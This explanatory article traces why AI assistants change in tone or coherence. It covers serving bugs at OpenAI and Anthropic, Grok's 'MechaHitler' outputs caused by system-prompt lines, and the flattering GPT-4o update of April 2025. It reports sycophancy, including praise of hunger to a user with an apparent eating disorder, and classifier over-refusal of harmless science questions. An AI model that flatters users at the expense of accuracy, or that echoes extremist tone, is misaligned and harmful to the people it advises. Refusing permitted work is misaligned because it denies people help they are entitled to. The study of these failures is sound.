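# Why AI assistants change in tone and coherence between versions, and how users judge what changed

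## What produces an assistant's manner, and four reasons it can change

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI release new versions of their AI assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) several times a year and adjust the current ones in between. Users often report afterwards that the assistant has become colder, stranger, wordier or less coherent, and some report the same thing in weeks when the company announced nothing. Since 2023, developers and outside researchers have traced a number of these complaints to a cause. Sometimes the developer intended the change. In other cases it was a side effect of training or product decisions, or the result of a software fault, and sometimes the system had not changed.

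The variety is less surprising once one knows that the model is only one of the parts that shape an assistant's answer. People tend to credit the answer to the model alone.

### How training sets a tone

A language model computes its replies from its weights, which are numbers set during training (many billions of them in a large model). The weights stay the same until the company replaces them, and talking to an assistant does not change them. Engineers call one fixed, dated set of weights a snapshot. Because a snapshot has a name and does not change, a tester who still has access to it can compare it with its successor.

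A model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of writing. At that point it has no settled manner and will continue any kind of text, from a legal brief to a quarrel. The manner comes from post-training, in which the developer teaches the model to behave as an assistant. Usually the model first learns to imitate example conversations. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces many replies, each reply gets a score (the reward signal), and training adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people who compare replies, from a second model that predicts what those people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

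Much of an assistant's tone comes indirectly from training on people's comparisons of replies. If the people comparing replies slightly prefer ones that open with a compliment, compliments score higher and become more common, even in situations the comparisons never covered and though nobody planned it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that training can accidentally teach behaviour at odds with the Model Spec, its published description of how it wants its models to behave. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations unlike those it trained on.

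### What the product adds

The product layer around the model consists of the system prompt, the default settings, the memory and the software that manages the conversation history. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model processes it as text, like the rest of the conversation, and a few lines can change the assistant's manner a great deal.

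On 8 July 2025 Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began to produce antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, an update to code upstream of the bot had restored deprecated instructions on how to treat users' posts. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, removing one component at a time to see what each contributed, and traced the behavior to three lines. They instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to write engaging replies just as a human would. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but in a thread that already contained extremist posts,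 matching the tone took precedence over refusing. Wccftech quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", which would mean the model's weights had not changed.

Users add instructions of their own and forget them. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, the essayist Gwern Branwen describes a user who complained that the Claude 4 models couldn't do even the simplest copyediting on his blog posts. Branwen doubted this, investigated, and found that the user had pasted an old ChatGPT system prompt into Claude, which made it say almost nothing. Branwen does not reproduce the prompt, so one can only guess at the mechanism. A request for brevity that only shortens one model's replies may well cause another to barely respond. This is a single anecdote, but anyone can check for the same problem by clearing their instructions and repeating the request. Length limits on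 instructions matter too. When Branwen later wrote new instructions for several assistants, ChatGPT's 1,500-character limit left no room for the part that banned certain stylistic tics, and the tics kept appearing in GPT-5's replies.

Memory works in much the same way, except that the user need not have typed anything into a settings page. The product saves notes from earlier conversations and gives them to the model in later ones, so a request for short answers, made once in a hurry, can make the assistant curt in general weeks later. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's current guidance, a model should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference unless the user asks for that, and should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used stored context.

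A long conversation can also change the assistant's manner. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole exchange as one long text, and the model continues it. The assistant's earlier replies are part of that text, so a manner that appears early tends to persist. As the exchange grows, the instructions at the top make up less of it, and models often follow them less closely. Once the text is longer than the model can take in, the product has to drop or summarise the older part. Someone who keeps a single conversation going for a month may see the assistant grow vague, even though a new conversation with the same version would go as it did on the first day.

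Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they do this. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) asked Anthropic's newest model for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, using all five settings. The output was 1,929 tokens at the lowest setting and 14,430 at the highest. Most people never change this setting, so the default matters. A change to the default was part of the complaints about Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

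### When a different model answers

The model named on the screen is not always the one that wrote the reply. Some products, including ChatGPT since GPT-5, send each request to one of several models according to its content or difficulty. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the model in Willison's test, on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. If a classifier flagged a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions on average.

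An average like that hides differences between subjects. The testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site. A biologist and a lawyer who both chose "Fable 5" from the menu were therefore using different assistants. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also differ in manner. Simon Willison asked both for a dated list of his own software projects, with his surname misspelt and search switched off. Opus 4.8 began with a paragraph about wanting to be honest and not invent entries, then listed a handful of well-known projects. Fable 5 corrected the spelling, warned that the list could not be complete and gave fifteen dated entries. A user who moved between the two without noticing could easily conclude that Claude had suddenly become timid.

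Anthropic meant people to notice the switch between models. Its documentation, which Constellation Research quotes, says that users see a notice when the switch happens and a label on the reply. Claude Code, however, recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer text, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators who had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task. Developers who used the model through Anthropic's API got only a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on.

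### Running the weights, and drawing the words

The serving layer is the hardware and software that run the weights and turn their output into text. A large company runs copies of the same weights on many thousands of chips, sometimes of different makes, and processes many users' requests together to save time. The serving layer should not affect an assistant's manner when it works correctly, but a fault can fill replies with nonsense or words from the wrong language, as happened to ChatGPT in 2024 and to Claude in 2025.

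Even an assistant that is working properly gives different answers to the same question. At each position in the reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the pick favours the likeliest tokens. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the candidates for a reply's first word are "Sure" at 60 percent, "Unfortunately" at 30 percent and "Well" at 10 percent when T = 1, they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent when T = 0.5. The chosen word affects everything after it, because the model continues from what it has already written.

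Chance of this kind is enough to produce sincere complaints. If an assistant has always been brusque in one conversation out of ten, and a million users each have ten conversations a week, about 70,000 of them will have at least three brusque conversations in any given week. Some will say in public that the model has changed. Willison's pelicans are a small example of the same effect. The "high" effort setting used fewer tokens (2,057) than the "medium" setting (2,290), a result that nobody intended and that would probably not hold over a few dozen repetitions.

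### Four explanations

A reported change can have one or more of four explanations. An intended change is a difference in behaviour that the developer aimed for. A side effect is an unintended result of a deliberate change to the training or the product. A fault is hardware or software not working as designed. Finally, the system may not have changed, only the user's context, luck, familiarity or expectations. A reward signal that unintentionally makes compliments more common causes a side effect rather than a fault, because it is working as designed, unlike a chip that returns wrong numbers.

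Branwen's copyediting case involved no change in the system, since Claude was doing what the pasted text led it to do. The Fable 5 routing was an intended change. Grok is harder to classify. xAI called its behaviour a fault, because code brought in instructions that the company had retired. But xAI had also deliberately edited Grok's published instructions only days before. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend the company told the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described complaints about the new instructions on the morning of the outburst, and The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* analysis, links the praise of Hitler to the "politically incorrect" edit. If that is right, the tilt was intended and the praise of Hitler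 was a side effect. Both explanations can be partly true, and the retired line about offending the politically correct is so similar to the new one that nobody outside xAI can easily tell how much each contributed. The ablations could show this, but the company gave only their conclusion.

Users and journalists often ask whether a change was intended or a regression. Software engineers use "regression" for any change that makes a system worse at something it did well, whatever the cause, so an intended change can also be a regression. Vals AI, for example, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 got 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, which placed it second among the models tested, but 55.56 percent and 94th place when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic had deliberately accepted such refusals. It wrote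 at launch that the classifiers were stricter than ideal, would sometimes catch harmless requests and would frustrate some users, and that it accepted this in order to release the model sooner. A chemist whose harmless question was refused could reasonably say the model had become worse, but the refusal wasn't a bug.

The remedy depends on the cause. A company can repair a fault, and will usually want to. A side effect may need new training or a rewritten prompt. If the change was intended, a user can only argue against it or adjust any available settings. If nothing has changed, the remedy is to clear the stored instructions and try again several times.

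### What documents show about intent

Calling a change intended requires some evidence of what the developer was aiming for, and companies publish several kinds. Release notes list what changed in a version, and a launch post describes the changes at greater length, with a good deal of advertising. A system card, released with a new model, reports on its safety and ability tests. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the company wants its models to act in general.

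Fable 5's launch post is about as good as such evidence gets. Before anyone had complained, it listed the topics, the substitute model and the rough share of sessions affected, and said that some harmless requests would be caught. Usually there is less evidence. Release notes cannot mention a fault or side effect that the company has not yet found, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence that nothing happened. System cards mostly cover other things. The alignment assessment that Anthropic summarised for Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, measured deception and cooperation with misuse, but not whether the prose had become colder. And a company can publish its system prompt, as xAI did, without outsiders learning what other text forgotten code is adding to it.

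Behaviour specifications look more promising. OpenAI argues that a public target "helps people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". But OpenAI also says in the same post that it aims to write its Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, so a model may fall short only because training has not caught up. The Spec also covers only the model, not other parts of the product such as custom instructions and memory.

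*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures how often OpenAI's models comply with the Spec, using 596 short prompts, each tied to one of 225 clauses or topics in it. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the prompts are few for so broad a document and the older models were trained under earlier versions of it. GPT-5 Thinking, the grader, also scored highest. Still, if a good model departs from the Spec in something like one reply in eight, finding a departure does not show that anything has changed, because the model may have behaved that way since its release.

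The Spec became a weaker guide to tone on 29 October 2026. An earlier edition had a section on the default conversational style, which OpenAI summed up as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and another on formatting. OpenAI then reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and removed most of the detailed style guidance (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI also says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

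The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and argued that more than style had been lost. Mowshowitz objected to the removal of "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious", seeing them as matters of character that should have been made more prominent. The objection has some force here, because users who call an assistant cold are seldom complaining about its formatting.

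Users can still check some complaints against the Spec, which keeps objectivity as the default. A model may take a particular side if someone asks, but it should not assume they want this because it thinks they would like to hear it. A user can cite that default when GPT agrees with everything, but has much less to cite when it seems wordier or cooler than in September. Under guidance that lets a model adapt its style to the user, the same weights can properly sound different to two people, or to one person whose stored preferences have changed.

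## Garbled replies from serving faults: ChatGPT in 2024 and Claude in 2025

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with nonsense. Replies often started sensibly and then became incoherent. Some mixed English with Spanish, and others repeated a phrase until it filled the screen, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*. PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* reprinted a reply that invited the user to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". The AI critic Gary Marcus ran a poll on X about the cause, and most respondents guessed "corrupted weights", according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind*.

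OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), attributes the fault to an optimisation released that day rather than to the model's weights. A language model handles text as numbers, each standing for one token in its vocabulary, and the bug was in the step that chooses the numbers. ChatGPT was choosing slightly wrong numbers, which can stand for unrelated words. The errors came from inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), which gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI marked the cause as identified seven minutes after it opened the incident, and ChatGPT was back to normal the next day. The report is a few sentences long and gives no figure for the number of users affected.

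### From a list of probabilities to a word

Errors of this kind can spoil a reply even when the risk at each token is small. Suppose an assistant is explaining how to boil an egg and has written "Put the egg in a pan of". The model might give "water" a probability of 90 percent, "cold" 6, "boiling" 3 and "salted" 0.9. The last 0.1 percent is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, perhaps 200,000 tokens, nearly all of them absurd here. The software draws again for every token. If the risk were 0.1 percent each time, the chance of at least one absurd word in a reply of 650 tokens (about 500 words) would be 1 − 0.999^650, or nearly half.

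Developers prevent this with top-p sampling. The software goes down the list from the most likely token, adding up probabilities until the total reaches a threshold p, and discards the remaining tokens. With p = 0.99, it keeps "water", "cold" and "boiling", rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those three.

Now suppose that an arithmetic error gives a Thai greeting, whose true probability is almost zero, a value of 0.43. The values on the list now add up to 1.43, so after rescaling the greeting has a probability of 30 percent and "water" has only 63 percent. Top-p sampling does not exclude the greeting, because it is now second on the list. In about three replies out of ten, the user would see a Thai greeting in place of the word "water".

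Another kind of error removes the most likely token. Without "water", the probability of "cold" rises to 60 percent and that of "boiling" to 30. The reply will probably continue "a pan of cold water", which is a good instruction. The same error is serious where only one continuation is right, such as a digit in a sum or a closing bracket in a program.

ChatGPT's replies probably got worse as they went on because the model was continuing from its own nonsense.

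### Claude requests on the wrong servers

In April 2024, when users said that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", Clinton wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). An unchanging file is good evidence that the weights stayed the same, but it doesn't show that the software did. By August 2025 Claude ran on three makes of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each with its own optimisations. Customers reached it through Anthropic's apps and API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

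*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2025, describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September. The first began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to load balancing (how requests are shared among servers) that unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

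About 30 percent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Among the cloud services, Anthropic reported that misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests on Vertex AI.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. If each message had a separate 16 percent chance of being misrouted, 97 percent of twenty-message conversations would contain at least one bad reply, and most users would have a similar, mildly annoying experience. With perfectly sticky routing, 16 percent of conversations would be bad throughout and the rest would be fine. The real system was somewhere in between, so one person could get bad replies from Claude all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.

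Anthropic did not explain why servers set up for long texts gave worse answers to short ones. A bug in open-source software shows how a wrong setting can worsen a sound model's answers. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bug, which was in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and affected Google's model Gemma 3. Five out of every six layers in Gemma 3 are meant to use sliding-window attention, which lets each token draw on only a limited stretch of the preceding text. vLLM applied the limit to every layer. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by nearly 30 percent, without any error message. When asked to total a sandwich order, Gemma 3 correctly worked out $15, $3 and $2 for the items, but then added them up as "15 + 15 + 15" and gave a total of $100 with delivery and tip. The right answer was $29. Developers took three months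 to find the cause.

Anthropic corrected its routing on 4 September. It finished rolling out the fix to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September.

### Stray Thai characters and a missing first choice

The second fault most resembled ChatGPT's in 2024. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but not the cloud services. Anthropic undid the change and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It did not say what share of requests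 the fault affected.

The third fault had a longer history. A large model is split across dozens of chips, so ranking its candidate tokens is slow because it means comparing numbers across chips. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most likely tokens and is meant to make mistakes only near the bottom of the list, where they hardly matter. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, a setting at which it should always choose that token, and they added a workaround.

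They later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) could set some steps to run in the more precise 32-bit format. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. Bf16 numbers just below one are about 0.004 apart, so a probability of 0.901 is rounded to 0.9023. If one step records 0.9023 as the highest probability and the next searches for a token whose unrounded probability is at least that high, it finds none, and the most likely token is dropped.

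In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), Anthropic released new sampling code that dealt with the rounding, and removed the workaround as no longer necessary. Nobody had known that the workaround was also hiding a deeper bug. The compiled version of approximate top-k returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and with certain model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on the debugging tools could change the outcome. The code that reproduced the bug on a TPU gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

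Engineers confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change on 4 September. They did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, since they could not reproduce the bug in that model. Anthropic also replaced the approximate ranking with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient, and worked with the compiler's engineers on a repair. Again it gave no figure for the share of requests affected. It said the new method might slightly change which tokens pass the top-p threshold, so a few developers might want to adjust their settings.

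### Why the faults took weeks to find

Early in August, Anthropic could not tell the complaints from the ones it usually received. By late August they had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate, but they were inconsistent with a single cause because users' exposure to the three faults depended on their model and platform. On 27 August, a Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's own platform could have encountered the first fault or the second, and possibly the third. An Opus 4.1 user could have encountered only the second, and a Haiku 3.5 user only the third. Someone using Sonnet 4 through Bedrock was exposed only to the first, and very rarely.

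Anthropic's tests did not show the decline. Before a release, the company relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. It says these missed the problem because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and because the evaluations were too noisy. Arithmetic supports the second point. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, chance typically moves its score on a 500-question test by about 1.8 points. If misrouted requests scored 30 points lower, a misrouting rate of 0.8 percent would lower the average by only 0.24 points. In the worst hour, the average would have fallen by nearly five points, but only a test that went through the same routing as customers' requests could have detected that. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

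Privacy rules also slowed the work, because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

The faults came to light largely through users' reports. Anthropic thanked users on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. In the clearest case, engineers had already found the top-k fault in Haiku 3.5 when they noticed that complaints about Opus 3 matched it. General remarks that Claude had become stupid could not have revealed this match, because they would have fitted any of the three faults.

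OpenAI made such matching easier that autumn, when it investigated complaints about its programming assistant Codex. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The team also tested each type of hardware, found slight problems with some older machines and took those machines out of service. It found no single large fault behind the complaints and attributed them to several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour over time.

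### The suspicion of deliberate cuts

Many customers had a simpler explanation, that Anthropic was saving money. A company spends less if it stores a model's weights with less precision or quietly substitutes a smaller model. The timing also looked bad, because Anthropic had tightened Claude Code's usage limits on 28 August. One subscriber, in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), suggested that the company had either rushed out the limits and broken something or "intentionally degraded quality to manage load, then lied about it". The subscriber called on Anthropic to publish its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times.

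On 9 September, Anthropic wrote on its status page that it never intentionally degrades quality because of demand or other factors. In its postmortem, it said more bluntly, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," and attributed the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone".

The suspicion had some basis, because work on efficiency did help to make the answers worse. The second fault came from an optimisation for speed, and the third from a shortcut that Anthropic took for the same reason. In a notice of 29 August, which IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces, the company said that it often changes its systems to improve "efficiency and throughput" but always intends to keep the quality the same. The evidence does not show, however, that anyone at Anthropic knew the changes were making answers worse and accepted it. Deliberately trading quality for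 efficiency would be unlikely to produce stray Thai characters, and the company gave up some efficiency to repair the third fault.

Outsiders could check parts of this account. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) named the compiler setting involved and included code that reproduced the bugs, so specialists could judge whether the mechanism made sense. Customers could compare the published figures with their own experience. One person who used Claude Code through Vertex AI said in a Hacker News discussion of the report that they had never noticed any decline, as would be expected if fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests there were affected.

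Users could check little else. Only Anthropic had the routing logs, and it published dates and routing shares but no full change log, which was about half of what the angry subscriber had asked for. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that customers can measure a service's downtime but have no comparable way to prove that its answers got worse. Statistical audits can detect a change in a served model, but they need samples from before the trouble began. The technical detail makes the account of the three bugs credible, but nobody outside the company could verify the broader claim that bugs "alone" were responsible.

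Worse replies from Claude at busy times would not have settled the matter either, because some faults appear only under heavy load. In 2026 users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, rare characters and repetition during long programming tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's technical report, engineers could not reproduce the trouble until they simulated heavy traffic, when it appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests. The system was reusing memory that was still in use for earlier work, but to a user the result would look the same as a company cutting quality at peak hours.

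### Which symptoms point to a serving fault

Wrong scripts and broken syntax are the strongest signs of a serving fault. A new system prompt or a round of post-training can easily make a model curt or wordy, but would rarely make it put Thai into an English sentence or leave out a bracket it normally gets right. The Codex investigation also found that some answers switched from English to another language in mid-sentence, in one example to Korean, because of a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

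Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, looked at such symptoms more systematically. They examined 929 bugs in five open-source programs for running models. In 102 of these the output text itself was wrong:

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Incoherent meaning | 20 |
| Different output with all randomness switched off | 17 |
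| Far too short, or never ending | 15 |
| Endless repetition | 13 |

These figures come from bug trackers, so they show what serving faults look like to the people who report them. They cannot show how often garbled text has another cause, such as a developer setting the temperature too high.

Sudden onset is a weaker sign of a serving fault, because a new model or system prompt also arrives all at once. It is stronger evidence when the company has announced no release. Anthropic dated the start of the trouble with Opus 4.1 to 17:30 UTC on 25 August, when it rolled out new serving software. But the routing fault affected under one percent of requests for more than three weeks before it became obvious.

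Differences between platforms can help locate the cause. If the same model with the same instructions does worse through one cloud service than through another, the serving layer is probably the cause. If an app gets worse while the API does not, the cause is more likely to be the product layer, as it was in the case described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026).

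When a model recovers without being replaced, that also suggests its weights did not change. Opus 4.1 returned to normal under the same version name after 56.5 hours. Willison (2025) found the case notable because complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded, but this one was real. Quick recovery does not rule out a faulty system prompt, though, because a company can withdraw one just as quickly, as xAI did with Grok's.

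Serving faults do not always produce the more obvious symptoms. Gu and colleagues studied 90 bugs in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. All of the bugs had degraded the output without raising an error, and the most common symptom, at 43.8 percent, was text that read normally but scored worse on tests.

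## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began telling users they were brilliant. Its software was working as designed, but the model had changed. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, so the same name had covered several sets of weights. OpenAI began rolling out the April update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and made no special announcement.

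Users quickly noticed the flattery. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with aphorisms praising hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

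By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A system prompt can restrain behaviour that comes from a model's weights, but OpenAI had to replace the weights to remove the flattery.

OpenAI explained the update twice. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and gave few details. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", and *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary, called it "paper thin". The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described the training and the decision to launch. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from this second account.

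### How flattery came to score higher

In reinforcement learning, a reply can receive several scores. OpenAI scores replies on several qualities, including whether they are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Training requires a single number, so a developer typically multiplies each score by a chosen weight (unrelated to the model's own weights) and adds up the results. The balance between the scores determines which replies the model learns to produce.

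The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people click the buttons right after reading a reply, so one that praises a bad plan can please them and get a thumbs-up before the plan fails. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

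An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone touching the primary signal. Someone asks whether to quit a job and open a café. A candid reply points out that the rent would swallow the profit, and a flattering one calls the plan visionary and recommends resigning tomorrow. The primary signal gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering one 5. Users' thumbs give them 4 and 9. The primary signal always has a weight of 1, while the weight of the thumbs varies:

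| Weight of the thumbs signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8 + 1.60 = 9.60 | 5 + 3.60 = 8.60 |
| 0.55 | 8 + 2.20 = 10.20 | 5 + 4.95 = 9.95 |
| 0.70 | 8 + 2.80 = 10.80 | 5 + 6.30 = 11.30 |

The flattering reply wins once the weight on the thumbs ratings passes 0.6. The primary signal still favors the candid reply by three points, but the weighted thumbs ratings favor the flattering reply by more. Suppose two engineers each propose raising the weight by 0.15 and test their proposals separately, starting from 0.40. Both would find that the candid reply still wins at 0.55. The flattering reply would win only if both changes were combined, raising the weight to 0.70.

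OpenAI suspects that several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published neither the weights nor any scores, so outsiders can't work out how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

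Training can also turn a slight advantage in score into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shows that sycophancy grows with the pressure of training if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies the model could already produce. In the usual idealised account of this training, the odds of a type of reply are multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is its advantage in reward and β is how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model flatters in 20 percent of its replies and flattery earns half a point more reward. Training raises that share to about 40 percent with β at 0.5 and about 65 percent with β at 0.25, though the raters' preference is the same in both cases. The paper proposes a constraint that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level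 before RLHF.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran the new model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could stop a launch concentrated on malicious users rather than people with ordinary requests, such as an opinion on a business plan.

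OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new version. It compared the two versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used them. Those who had the new version seemed to like it.

Only the expert testers, employees who spent a lot of time talking to each new model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks", had misgivings. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The update had done well in evaluations and an A/B test, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of a few subjective remarks. It released the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

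I̶t is easy to see why the numbers prevailed.

The testers had not named a problem, and OpenAI had no formal rule for blocking a launch over an odd personality. But the A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also just used to help train the model. If users overrate flattery, a model trained to earn high ratings will do well in such a test because it flatters them.

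The good offline results are also unsurprising, because a standard knowledge test can miss sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. One was told to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four scored between 53 and 54.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a standard test of knowledge. They were also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first persona finished with 81.9 percent correct, the one with no special instructions with 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7 percent.

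OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating invented things as fact) as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that.

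### How people rate flattering replies

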